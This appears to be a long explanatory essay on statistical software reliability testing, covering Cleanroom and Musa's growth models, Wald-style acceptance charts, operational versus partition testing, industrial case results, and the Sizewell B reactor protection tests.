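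Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, described a procedure for Cleanroom projects that ended in a standard estimate of the program's mean time to failure at release. Mills and colleagues later explained the problem it addressed. Each correction makes a slightly different program, which receives only a little testing before the next correction replaces it, so no single version has enough data for a confident estimate. They linked the versions with a formula:

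mean time to failure after c changes = M × R^c

M is the mean time to failure of the first version, and R is the factor by which each change improves it. If the first version averages 100 sessions between failures and R is 1.3, the mean after 10 changes is 100 × 1.3^10, or about 1,380 sessions.

A constant factor makes sense if faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Suppose the most frequent fault causes 0.1 failures an hour, the next 0.05, and so on, halving each time. Together they cause 0.2 failures an hour, so the mean time to failure is 5 hours. Random testing will tend to find the most frequent fault first, and fixing it leaves 0.1 failures an hour, or 10 hours between failures. The next fix raises this to 20 hours. Each fix doubles the mean time, so R is 2. If the program had ten faults that caused failures equally often, the first fix would multiply the mean time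 by only 10/9, while the ninth would double it. Mills argued that Adams's data showed growth at a roughly constant rate.

To estimate M and R, the testers record how long each version runs before it fails. The formula is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they can fit it by least squares. Suppose the first version runs for 10 sessions before a failure, and the next four versions, each with one more fix, run for 30, 20, 90 and 60. The fit needs a correction because the logarithm of a random waiting time is, on average, lower than the logarithm of its mean. With that correction, M is about 22 sessions and R is about 1.6, so the predicted mean after the fifth fix is about 230 sessions. Five waiting times are very little data, though, and one standard error either side of that prediction gives a range from about 60 sessions to almost 900.

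That range also assumes that the model is right. According to Kouchakdjian and colleagues, the model assumes that the times between failures follow an exponential distribution and that no fix introduces a new failure. The same handbook reports that 15 percent of fixes do introduce one, even with the best programmers. Mills and colleagues described the model, together with the method of estimating M and R, as a basis for the contract between buyer and seller. An agreed calculation would settle a dispute about whether the seller had met the target, but it would not make the forecast more accurate.

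By 1993, Mills was relying on failure-free testing instead. He argued that a program with hundreds or thousands of errors may behave statistically like hardware that fails at random, but not once there are fewer than 0.1 failures per thousand lines of code. At that point, the software is either correct or not, and he thought the only useful record was how long the current version had run without failing.

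### Musa's growth models

Musa measured progress by failure intensity, the number of failures per hour of operation. In his basic execution time model, each failure that testers find and programmers correct lowers the intensity by the same amount. In his logarithmic model, each lowers it by the same proportion. With m failures so far, the intensities are:

- basic model: initial intensity × (1 − m/N), where N is the total number of failures that testing would eventually reveal
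- logarithmic model: initial intensity × e^(−θm), where θ is the proportional reduction per failure

The logarithmic model has the same form as the Cleanroom model, because each fix multiplies the time between failures by a constant factor, e^θ.

The two models can agree early on and then give very different forecasts. Suppose a program starts at 20 failures per 1,000 hours, N is 100 and θ is 0.01. After 20 failures, the basic model gives an intensity of 16 and the logarithmic model 16.4, a difference too small to detect in test data. But if the target is 1 failure per 1,000 hours, the basic model predicts that the team will reach it after 95 failures, and the logarithmic model after 300. A manager setting a release date can't tell from the first 20 failures which forecast is right.

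*Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes how a team uses such models to plot estimated failure intensity over time and releases the program when the curve falls below the target. New code usually causes a spike, and a large spike after a small change suggests poor code or a change that affected many other modules. The predictions become useful only late in a project, when most of the code is in place and the failure rate is falling. One estimation package offers ten growth models, and the slides describe all such models as empirical approximations.

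### Accepting or rejecting a release

A company that buys a finished program has no fixes to track and wants to know whether the program is good enough. Musa gave buyers a chart for deciding this, which plots the number of failures so far against testing time. Two sloping lines divide the chart into regions for rejecting the program, accepting it and continuing the test. In the example from RIT, the first two failures fall in the region for continuing, and the third comes late enough for the buyer to accept the program. If failures three to seven had followed quickly, the buyer would have rejected it.

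The lines come from a sequential test of the kind that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares two possibilities, for example that the program fails at the target rate and that it fails at twice that rate. Let t be the testing time divided by the target time between failures. After n failures, the results are 2^n × e^(−t) times as likely at the doubled rate as at the target rate. If buyer and seller each accept a 10 percent risk of a wrong decision, the buyer accepts the program when this ratio falls to 1/9 and rejects it when it rises to 9. Taking logarithms gives the two lines:

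- accept when t ≥ 0.693n + 2.197
- reject when t ≤ 0.693n − 2.197

For a target of one failure per 1,000 hours, the rules are:

| Failures so far | Accept if testing reaches (hours) | Reject if the latest failure came by (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,197 | never |
| 1 | 2,890 | never |
| 2 | 3,584 | never |
| 3 | 4,277 | never |
| 4 | 4,970 | 575 |
| 5 | 5,663 | 1,269 |
| 6 | 6,356 | 1,962 |

Suppose a program fails at 700 hours and again at 1,600. The tester keeps running it, and if there is no third failure by 3,584 hours, the buyer accepts the program. If instead four more failures occur between 1,650 and 1,900 hours, the buyer rejects it at the sixth failure.

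The chart saves time because very good and very bad programs get a quick decision. It also allows some failures, whereas the zero-failure test ends at the first one. But acceptance means only that the program is unlikely to fail at twice the target rate or more, and a program that fails at twice that rate still has roughly a 10 percent chance of acceptance. According to RIT's slides, the statistics are sounder here than in a growth curve because the code does not change during the test.

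### One failure in a billion hours

The length of the test depends on the target, and for some systems the target is extremely strict. RIT's slides reproduce Musa's suggested targets:

| Impact of one failure | Target failures per hour | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths, or more than $1 billion | 0.000000001 | 114,000 years |
| One or two deaths, or about $1 million | 0.000001 | 114 years |
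| $1,000 | 0.001 | 6 weeks |
| $100 | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| $10 | 0.1 | 10 hours |
| $1 | 1 | 1 hour |

In every row, the cost of a failure multiplied by its rate is about one dollar an hour, so Musa's targets keep the expected loss constant. This is a reasonable way to set targets, but it does not ensure that anyone can check them.

For a system that runs continuously, reliability is measured over hours instead of demands. If the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T = 2.9957/λ. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours would therefore take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years, and any change to the program would restart the test. A hundred machines that run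 for a year without a failure show, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about 3.4 failures in a million hours, which does not meet even Musa's target for systems where one or two lives are at stake.

A thousand computers simulating use at 100 times real speed would finish the testing in about three and a half years. But the testers would then have to show that their simulated conditions match real ones closely enough to include events that occur once in hundreds of millions of hours, and they would have hardly any observations of such events to check against.

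The Bayesian calculation leads to much the same limit. Suppose a tester starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the program then runs for x hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another t hours works out at

x / (x + t)

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours is 10,000/11,000, or about 91 percent, and the chance of surviving the next 10,000 is one half. A failure-free test therefore supports confident claims only about periods much shorter than the test. After a 10,000-hour test, a tester could believe that the failure rate is one in a billion hours only if she had been almost as sure of it beforehand.

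Some systems do have requirements at this level, such as the flight-control computers of fly-by-wire airliners. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that showing a system meets them is more often the obstacle than building it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate trigger for their paper was the requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour.

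IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, the standard also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. This limit matters much less for ordinary software, where automated testing can show that a target of one failure in 1,000 or 10,000 demands has been met.

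### Four conditions

Every calculation so far assumes that testers sample from the true profile, that their tests are independent, that the oracle judges each outcome correctly and that the system does not change. Projects meet these conditions only approximately, and the size of the resulting error depends on which condition they violate.

If testers sample from a profile that differs from real use, they estimate reliability for that profile rather than for real use. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error, and demands with zero probability in the profile are never tested. Parts of a program can go untested even when the profile is accurate. Trammell and Poore describe a failure that blocks part of a program. If testers record the failure once and continue, they never reach the functions behind it, so the count includes no successes or failures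 from those functions. Trammell and Poore recommend stopping the tests to produce a new version.

Tests are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the probability that another fails. Programs often violate this condition because they store data between runs. A session that corrupts a file may cause the next five to fail, and the tester would then count one fault's effects as six failures. Trammell and Poore advise defining each test case to last longer than the program keeps its internal data, for example from starting the program to closing it. Testers should also choose the stored files at random, in the proportions that users have them.

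Dependence between test results can greatly reduce the information in a sample. Suppose a tester collects 2,000 results from 100 long sessions, with 20 results in each, and the correlation between results in the same session is 0.3. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as for independent tests, so the 2,000 results are only as informative as about 300 independent ones. Zhao makes the same general point about samples of that size. Exact repetition is worse because it adds no information. If a deterministic program starts from the same state every time, running 300 cases ten times each gives 3,000 passes, but the upper bound on the failure rate is still one in 100 demands, not one in 1,000.

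The oracle can miss real failures or report false ones. If it misses half of all failures, 2,995 recorded passes support a bound of two failures in 1,000 demands instead of one. If it wrongly reports a failure once in every 1,000 correct outcomes, a perfect program has only a 5 percent chance of passing all 2,995 tests. When a person is the oracle, the error rate can also change during the test. Trammell and Poore describe a tester who returns from a break and notices a fault that must have been on her screen for hours, and two colleagues who see the same event and record it differently. Their remedies are limits on session length, written guidance and occasional paired tests with the chief engineer. The specification must also stay fixed while testers examine a version, so that the same behaviour always gets the same verdict.

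Trammell and Poore treat any change to the software as the start of a new experiment, even a small correction that a programmer makes overnight without telling the testers. Suppose the program passes 2,000 tests before that correction and 995 after it. Only the 995 apply to the current program, and they show with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 demands in 1,000. Trammell and Poore say that testers may rerun old test cases for peace of mind but should not count them as new random tests, because programmers have already corrected the program to pass them. According to Zhao, a change in the hardware, configuration or environment can also invalidate a claim, so testers may have to start again even if nobody has edited the program.

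## Did testing by expected use make software more reliable?

Operational testing measures how reliable a program is, and its advocates also believed it was the quickest way to make a program reliable. In 1993 Mills argued that fixing the next fault found by operational testing raises the mean time to failure about 30 times as much as fixing the next one found by coverage testing. In coverage testing, testers choose inputs that together run every part of the code, often including both outcomes of every branch.

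### Mills's factor of 30

Mills started from Adams's figures for nine IBM products, in which a few faults cause most of the failures. He assumed that coverage testing is equally likely to find any remaining fault next, while operational testing finds faults in proportion to how often they cause failures. For each class of fault, he multiplied the chance that the next fault found belongs to that class by the failure rate that fixing it would remove.

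For example, some faults each cause a failure every five years, or 200 in 1,000 years of use. They make up 1.1 percent of all faults but cause 23.6 percent of failures. They therefore contribute 0.011 × 200 = 2.2 to the total for coverage testing and 0.236 × 200 = 47 to the total for operational testing. With Mills's months converted to years, the full calculation is:

| Average years of use between failures from one such fault | Coverage testing (failures removed per 1,000 years) | Operational testing (failures removed per 1,000 years) |
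|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.07 | 0.002 |
| 1,580 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 158 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 15.8 | 1.6 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 47 |
| 1.58 | 3.2 | 216 |
| Total | 9.3 | 277 |

On average, the next fault that operational testing finds would have caused one failure in 3.6 years of use, compared with one in about 108 years for the next fault that coverage testing finds. This roughly 30-fold difference would disappear if every fault caused failures equally often, and it grows as the failure rates spread further apart.

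The ratio compares the two methods per fault found, not per hour of testing. Mills conceded that coverage testing may find more faults in a program that has many. If it found 30 faults in the time operational testing took to find one, the two methods would improve the program equally. He also had no measurements to show that coverage testing finds rare faults as easily as frequent ones.

The advantage also shrinks as testing proceeds. Nearly four fifths of the operational total comes from the most frequent class of faults, which makes up only half a percent of all faults. Once testers have fixed those, the same calculation for the remaining faults gives a ratio of about 15, and after they fix the next most frequent class, about 8. Operational testing therefore helps most at the start, while a program still has faults that users would soon notice.

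Mills supported the calculation with a story about an operating system group that tested a major revision by coverage. The system ran for only seconds between crashes for weeks. The group then reluctantly let users run their own jobs for a weekend and fixed the faults those jobs exposed, after which the time between crashes rose to minutes. The story fits his argument, but he didn't name the group or the system.

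### When each kind of testing does better

Other researchers had compared random tests with targeted ones using models of imaginary programs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, extended Duran and Ntafos's 1984 comparison of random testing with partition testing. In partition testing, the tester divides the possible inputs into groups that she expects the program to treat alike, then tries at least one input from each group. Most people expected partition testing to find failures much more reliably than the same number of random tests.

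Suppose a program's inputs fall into 50 groups, all equally common in use, and the program fails on every input in one group and on none in the others. Partition testing with one test per group is certain to find the failure. Fifty random tests find it with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent, because some groups can get several tests and others none. This is close to the worst result for random testing in Hamlet and Taylor's simplest model, where its chance of finding a failure is always at least 63 percent of partition testing's.

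Duran and Ntafos used a less extreme model, in which groups of inputs had unequal shares of use. Inputs in about 2 percent of the groups almost always failed, and inputs in the rest failed less than 5 percent of the time. Random and partition testing were then almost equally likely to find a failure. In one case, 32 random tests did as well on average as 25 partition tests, so a tester who could easily produce the extra tests would lose nothing by testing randomly.

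Hamlet and Taylor thought these results might depend on the model, partly because its programs failed on about 4 percent of inputs, far more often than released software should. They varied the number of input groups and how uniformly each group failed, but random testing remained at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing. Partition testing gained more when the failure-prone groups were rarely used, and it was clearly better in some cases with low overall failure rates. They concluded that its advantage comes from putting extra tests where failures are likely, so dividing the inputs does not help much unless the tester already has a good idea of where to look.

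All these comparisons counted a method as successful if it found at least one failure. A tester could meet that standard by finding a failure that users would rarely encounter while missing a common one. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, instead calculated the probability that the program fails in use after testers have fixed every failure they found.

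Suppose a program has one fault, which causes a failure on a proportion q of demands in real use. Fault-finding tests trigger it with probability d. After T tests, the expected probability of failure on demand is:

- after operational testing: q × (1 − q)^T
- after fault-finding testing: q × (1 − d)^T

With the same number of tests, fault-finding testing produces a more reliable program than operational testing if d, the chance that a fault-finding test triggers the fault, is greater than q, the chance that ordinary use does. If the numbers of tests differ, fault-finding testing is better when d times the number of fault-finding tests is greater than q times the number of operational tests. For example, if a fault causes a failure once in 1,000 demands in use and once in 100 fault-finding tests, fault-finding testing is better unless each of its tests costs more than about ten times as much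 as an operational test.

A program with several faults can give a different result. In the invented telephone exchange, fault A drops 1.9 percent of calls and fault B drops 0.1 percent. Suppose a tester who likes odd combinations triggers fault B in 30 percent of her tests and fault A in 0.5 percent. After 50 tests she has almost certainly found and fixed fault B but has only a 22 percent chance of having found fault A. The expected failure rate is then about 1.5 percent (0.019 × 0.995^50).

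Her colleague draws 50 calls from the operational profile. He has a 36 percent chance of seeing no failure, but on average he leaves the exchange with a failure rate of 0.8 percent, because he is much more likely to find fault A. If someone had already fixed fault A, she would do far better than he would. She would almost certainly remove fault B with her 50 calls, while he would reduce the expected failure rate only from 0.1 percent to 0.095 percent.

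When a program still has faults that often cause failures and that testers have not thought of, operational testing is likely to make it more reliable than fault-finding testing would. Fault-finding testing is likely to do better when the remaining faults rarely cause failures in use and testers can guess where they are. Frankl and colleagues thought that only fault-finding testing could further improve programs that already fail extremely rarely. Such testing may still achieve nothing if the testers look in the wrong places or find only failures that would practically never occur in use.

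The model assumes that testers notice every failure, that each correction works and adds no new failures, and that everyone would correct a given failure in the same way. Frankl and colleagues considered the last assumption unrealistic, especially for highly reliable programs. They also doubted that a program contains a definite number of faults, because two programmers can fix the same failure with different changes that affect different inputs. Mills's ratio, which depends on how IBM's programmers divided their corrections into separate faults, has the same problem.

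Only operational testing measures how reliable the resulting program is, whichever method improves it more. After the first tester fixes fault B, 0.5 percent of her tests fail, but the exchange still drops 1.9 percent of the public's calls. Hamlet and Taylor likewise argued that passing partition tests, however cleverly chosen, gives little reason for confidence in a program's daily performance.

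### The experiment at Maryland

Victor Basili and F. T. Baker, assisted by Richard Selby, compared Cleanroom with ordinary development in a controlled experiment in an undergraduate course at the University of Maryland. Over two academic years, 15 student teams, some of them using Cleanroom, built the same message-processing system in 1,000 to 2,000 lines of code. According to Mills and colleagues, Cleanroom gave better productivity and quality than interactive debugging, even though the students were using it for the first time. Mills also reported a positive result for reliability.

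Because every team built the same system, differences in the task cannot explain the result. But there were only 15 teams, and a few students can fully understand a 2,000-line program, which makes it easier to verify by reasoning than a large commercial system. The Cleanroom teams also changed several practices at once, so an advantage over teams that debugged interactively is evidence for the practices as a whole and does not show how much operational testing contributed.

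Mills later had seven undergraduate teams at the University of Florida use Cleanroom to build a common system in three stages. He described the results as uniformly successful, but mentioned no comparison group.

### Projects at NASA and IBM

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, at the Goddard Space Flight Center, tried Cleanroom on working software for satellites. The first project was a Fortran program for determining a spacecraft's attitude, the direction it points. Mills reported that the program's failure rate was a fifth of the rate for related systems that the laboratory had good measurements for, and that productivity was 70 percent higher. About 62 percent of the subroutines compiled correctly on the first attempt.

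In *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (1993), Linger reported a 50 percent improvement in quality and an 80 percent improvement in productivity for the same project. He gave its size as 40,000 lines, while Mills gave about 30,000. They may have counted lines and failures differently, but whether failures fell by half or by four fifths would matter a great deal to a customer.

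The laboratory then used Cleanroom for a 20,000-line attitude subsystem and a 150,000-line flight dynamics system. Testers found about as many faults per thousand lines in these as in the first project, so the results did not get worse as the programs got larger.

Linger worked at IBM's Cleanroom Software Technology Center, which trained and advised teams that were adopting the method. He collected results from projects that together produced more than half a million lines of code. They include:

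| Project | Thousands of lines | Faults found in testing, per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| IBM helicopter flight control | 33 | 2.3 |
| IBM product for restructuring COBOL programs | 85, of which 52 new | 3.4 |
| NASA satellite project 1 | 40 | 4.5 |
| NASA satellite projects 2 and 3 | 170 | 4.2 |
| IBM system product, by 50 people | 107 | 2.6 |
| IBM device controller | 40 | 1.8 |
| IBM printer application, first stage | 6.7 | 5.1 |
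| Martin Marietta documentation system | 1.8 | 0 |

The average over all the projects was 3.3 faults per thousand lines. Linger compared this with the 30 to 50 that he considered typical of traditional software when its programmers first run it. He pointed out that traditional projects often start counting only after the programmers have finished their private debugging, so a project that reports five faults per thousand lines may have had 25 or more. This is a fair point, but his figure for traditional software was a general estimate and did not come from matched projects.

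These numbers are also counts of faults, which Mills and colleagues had called "irrelevant and misleading" as a guide to reliability. A low count can mean that a program has few faults or that testers ran few tests. In one IBM project, the first 600 lines passed 130 statistical tests without a failure. If each test is one random demand, 130 passes show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 2.3 percent.

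Records of customers' use are better evidence. In an overview in the US Air Force Software Technology Support Center's *Cleanroom Pamphlet* (1995), Linger says that customers found only seven minor errors in the COBOL product in its first three years, and that the device controller ran for two years at more than 300 customer sites without an error. If all the sites used the controller throughout and reported every failure, that is at least 600 site-years, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 200 site-years. Few projects in this literature have evidence this strong, although it comes from the company that built the controller and promoted the method.

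### Ericsson, AT&T and Motorola

Linger's overview also covers a 374,000-line operating system at Ericsson, the Swedish telecommunications company. The project reported that development was 1.7 times as productive as before, and testing 1.6 times. These gains are consistent with fewer failures, since programmers who make fewer mistakes spend less time correcting them, but the figures do not measure how often the system failed for customers.

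Musa's best-known case was AT&T's Definity, a private telephone exchange for businesses. In his StickyMinds article, he compared two releases of the international version. When AT&T applied his method, customers reported a tenth as many problems, system testing took half as long, and total development time fell by 30 percent. Thousands of exchanges then ran for two years without a serious outage.

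A tenfold fall in customers' problems matters to users. Definity is also closer than the Cleanroom projects to a test of usage-based methods on their own, because Musa's method did not require programmers to adopt formal verification. But a company changes many things between releases, and the second release may have benefited from experience with the first or from a simpler set of new features. The number of reported problems also depends on how many customers install a release and how soon. Musa gave no figures that would rule out these explanations.

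The same difficulty affects a larger claim from Motorola. *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992) includes a discussion among practitioners. One of them, Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola, said that reported defects per thousand lines of the company's released software had fallen a hundredfold in four years. He credited this to using reliability measurements to decide when to release software, "plus other initiatives".

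Musa also cited a survey from late 1997, according to which half of Microsoft's software development groups, including those that worked on Windows and Word, had applied his kind of reliability engineering. These groups saw greater test coverage, better estimates of how much testing a product needed, clearer release criteria and better reviews of specifications. These benefits could all make software more reliable, but none is a measurement of reliability.

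### Which part of the method worked?

Linger's table gives the faults per thousand lines that remained after Cleanroom teams had verified their code, so these figures show how well the programmers had done before operational testing began.

Mills and colleagues reported that Cleanroom projects found more than 90 percent of their defects before first running the code, compared with a customary 60 percent. They also reported that total defects fell by as much as half, from an industry average of 50 to 60 per thousand lines. If 25 to 30 defects remained and 90 percent of them were found before the code ran, testing would have 2.5 to 3 left to find. This is close to the average of 3.3 that Linger reported several years later, so careful design and verification can account for nearly all of the low fault counts.

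One early project allows a more direct comparison because its programmers verified only the parts that provided about half of the product's function and developed the rest by traditional debugging. The verified parts had a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures, and programmers needed about a fifth as long to correct them. Mills and colleagues do not explain how the team decided which parts to verify. If it chose the simpler half, some of the difference would have appeared without verification.

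Mills's examples of nearly perfect software suggest that verification can work without a usage profile. A 25,000-line program that controlled the network for the 1980 US census ran for ten months without an observed failure. IBM's Wheelwriter typewriters, released in 1984, contained 65,000 lines of code and had millions of users, and Mills said nobody had ever detected a failure. He credited both results to formal verification, and for the typewriters also to extensive testing, but did not say that the testers drew their tests from a usage profile.

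The people may have mattered as much as the method. All 12 programmers on the helicopter project had passed IBM's courses in mathematical verification, and most teams in Linger's collection were small, often with four to seven members. Companies also tend to try a new method in a pilot project first and to publish the pilots that go well. However, the helicopter programmers were not enthusiasts at first. Mills recalled that they asked "why us?" and that their morale rose only when they found they could write accurate software without debugging it.

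To isolate the effect of operational testing, an experimenter could give copies of the same program to two groups of testers, with equal time and equally skilled programmers to correct the faults. One group would sample tests from the operational profile, and the other would look for faults by any other method. The experimenter would then run both corrected programs on a fresh random sample of demands and compare their failure rates. None of the projects described above did this. Frankl and colleagues reviewed the case studies in 1998 and found that neither side could really claim to have proved its case.

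Operational testing is still the most plausible explanation for part of the results. A development team that learns which features customers use most can focus its effort there, and Adams's data give good reason to expect fewer failures as a result. The size of the effect in practice is unknown because the industrial reports don't separate it from the effects of the companies' other changes.

### The argument over unit testing

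Cleanroom's most disputed rule was its ban on unit testing, in which programmers run each small part of a program before combining it with the others. Frankl and colleagues quote a 1997 criticism by Boris Beizer, who wrote widely on software testing, that Cleanroom leads to "false confidence". They added that experienced developers, such as those who write flight-control software, were profoundly disturbed by the suggestion that they should abandon fault-finding tests.

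The worry is reasonable when a team treats a modest number of passed tests as proof that its program is correct. A programmer who knows the code might find a rare fault in an afternoon by testing the part that contains it, while random tests would probably miss it. Verification may already have removed the fault, but Mills acknowledged that people make mistakes in proofs too.

Mills had argued for the ban in 1993, saying that corrections can introduce new and deeper faults because a programmer who is debugging tries to get the right output for one input and may not restore the correct behaviour for all of them. He said the faults that survived verification were usually simple oversights, which statistical tests found easily. He compared programmers who debug with the first typists, who looked at the keys because it seemed impossible to type any other way.

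Mills relied on Adams's figure of 15 percent, which came from products that IBM's customers were already using. A correction to a large released system may be much riskier than a programmer's correction to a 50-line routine she wrote that day, so the figure does not settle whether unit testing does more harm than good. Cleanroom's separate tests for critical cases partly address the concern about rare faults, but they do not help with faults that nobody has foreseen.

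Some later users of the method dropped the ban on unit testing. In *Statistical Usage Testing at Different Levels of Testing* (2018), Kaur, Khatri and colleagues proposed that Cleanroom teams test individual units as well as the whole system, because errors found early are cheaper to correct. They demonstrated the idea on a small program for keeping student records. But they gave every possible move from a screen the same probability, so their tests did not represent how a school would use the program.

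### Why most companies did not adopt it

Frankl and colleagues wrote in 1998 that only a small minority of industrial organisations tested software by simulating normal operation. Most developers believed that looking for failures directly was a cheaper way to make software reliable. Some large companies did adopt Musa's methods. AT&T made them a recommended practice in 1991, and the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics adopted them as a standard in 1993.

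Cleanroom required programmers to relearn much of their work. Mills compared this to learning to touch-type, where a student produces nothing useful for a week, while someone who looks at the keys can type something useful on the first day. Similarly, he thought, programmers could begin writing and debugging programs almost immediately but needed courses in formal specification and verification before they could work his way. IBM had the resources to teach more than 10,000 students in the 1980s, with a faculty of over 60. A smaller company would have had to pay for training before seeing any benefit, while its managers were already short of time.

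Linger's overview for the Air Force recommended starting with pilot projects and introducing the method in stages. He suggested that organisations with the least disciplined development processes might want to improve those before trying Cleanroom. This advice made adoption easier, but it meant that the companies with the most unreliable software were the last that could use the method. The Air Force centre declined to endorse Cleanroom over other methods and told organisations to evaluate it for themselves.

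Reliability measurement also had practical problems. James Yu of AT&T Bell Laboratories told the 1992 panel that serious failures such as outages seldom occur in a test environment, and that the statistical models are of little use for predicting them there. The models need enough failures to work with, so they are least useful for the kinds of failure that worry customers most. Brettschneider considered confidence intervals around reliability predictions almost worthless, because the data from ordinary projects, especially on testing time, were so irregular that a realistic interval would be too wide to help. He still used a simplified form of the models to decide when to release software, and advised colleagues to present them to developers as a help rather than a threat.

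William Everett, also of Bell Laboratories, worked with a number of AT&T projects that adopted the methods. He saw both successes and setbacks, and did not blame the setbacks on any major deficiency in the theory. Some of his main difficulties came from not understanding how to model the way customers use software, or how to set up test environments that match that use.

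## When can a usage profile be trusted, and what does an error in it cost?

The difficulties Everett saw came from the usage profile and the test environment, not from the statistics. A profile is a prediction of how a system will be used, and a tester can't check it by running more tests, because she draws all her tests from it. Her confidence in it has to come from what she knows about the system and the people or machines that use it.

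### Five conditions for a credible profile

Engineers had good reason to trust a profile when the system had a fixed set of operations, a specification that defined failure, a reset between demands, a large and steady population of users, and a release that nobody changed. A telephone exchange and a reactor protection system each meet some of these conditions well and others badly. The protection system shuts down ("trips") a nuclear reactor when measurements such as temperature or pressure leave the safe range. A demand on it is a plant incident, such as a loss of the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor.

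The operations of a telephone exchange are all known from the start, and a small share of them accounts for most of its use. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, cite Musa's finding that a fifth of the operations on AT&T's International Definity made up 90 percent of its use. The logic of reactor protection is also limited. According to Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, about 80 conventional logic diagrams can represent it for a pressurised water reactor. But the demands on the protection system come from the plant, and engineers have to work out beforehand everything that could go wrong there. Any incident they overlook will be missing from the profile.

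Testers can settle most arguments about whether a call failed by checking the specification, but the specification can be wrong. *Statistical reliability assessment of software-based systems* (Korhonen, Pulkkinen and Haapanen, 1997), a study for Finland's nuclear regulator, suggests that when a program correctly follows a mistaken specification, testers should probably count the error, because it casts doubt on how the developers worked.

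The oracle for reactor protection is simpler. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) point out that every simulated incident should end in a trip, so the tester only has to check whether the system tripped. Tests made up entirely of incidents can't reveal needless trips, which happen when nothing is wrong. Korhonen and colleagues consider these less important for safety, but say they may be evidence that the system can fail in other ways too.

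Operators normally reset a protection system after a trip, so the software handles each demand from the same starting state and one test can't affect the next. A telephone exchange carries many calls at once without such a reset, and a call may fail because of a database error or an overload that earlier calls left behind.

The exchange's usage profile is easier to estimate than a reactor's because the exchange has many users and a reactor does not. If 100,000 people make similar numbers of calls, one person who changes her habits hardly alters the frequencies, so last month's records are a good guide to next month's. For reactors, Welbourne says that a frequent incident such as a loss of feedwater can happen up to ten times a year, but the worst accidents may never happen in the life of a plant. Engineers therefore have to estimate the frequencies of those accidents by analysis.

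Strigini and Littlewood think this can work because engineers often know a physical plant well enough to judge how often it will need each function. They are more sceptical about systems that people use directly, such as management information systems. Forecasts of how these systems will be used are often wrong because users take advantage of new functions in ways nobody foresaw.

The protection system has the advantage because its release is fixed. Ford visited the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Suffolk and reported in *Sizewell B* (1993) that its protection software was in read-only memory, so operators could change calibrations but not add code. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects independent confidence-building work to use the final version of the software.

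Manufacturers of telephone exchanges keep selling new releases. Strigini and Littlewood warn that a new feature can change how often people use the old ones. If an exchange gains voice mail, for example, callers may stop redialling engaged numbers. In a critical system, a change to a minor function could alter the demands on the safety functions, so even a small change may require a new profile.

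### The tests at Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary safety system, which contained more than 100,000 lines of code. British practice requires a probabilistic safety assessment for a nuclear plant, so Sizewell B's owner, Nuclear Electric, needed a figure for how often the software would fail on demand. It claimed one failure in 1,000 demands.

That is a modest figure for a reactor. According to Welbourne, regulators typically want radioactive releases to happen less than about once in a million years in total. If some incidents happen ten times a year, protection can fail no more than about once in ten million demands. Welbourne thinks nobody can justify a failure rate lower than about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 demands for a single system, so a plant needs two systems that work differently. If a computer system fails once in 1,000 demands,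 its backup can fail no more than once in 10,000, and the two systems' failures must be independent. The secondary system at Sizewell B used no computers.

Testers could not cause real accidents, so they simulated them. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) described plans to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of that year, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Welbourne calls the method random trajectory testing, where a trajectory is the way the plant's measurements change during an incident.

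In *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) explain that simulated incidents must occur with realistic frequencies, as well as produce inputs that the plant could have produced. They randomised an existing plant model, which had no random element, so that its outputs followed the distribution of demands expected in operation. For a leaking pipe, a tester might draw the size of the hole and the reactor's power level at random, use the model to calculate how pressure and temperature change, and feed those values to the protection system.

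Testers ran Sizewell B's software on 5,000 simulated demands, according to Bishop and Povyakalo. Passing 5,000 independent demands gives 99.3 percent confidence that a program fails less than once per 1,000 demands. If a test had failed, the testers would have had to correct the software and start over.

Strigini and Littlewood say that statistical testing was an afterthought at Sizewell B. The licensing process already required tests with simulated incidents, which needed an expensive harness and simulator, so managing those tests statistically added little to the cost. Welbourne lists the other evidence regulators demanded, including reviews of the documents and code, an independent assessment and a demonstration that the installed code matched the source code. He quotes a total of 250 man-years of effort.

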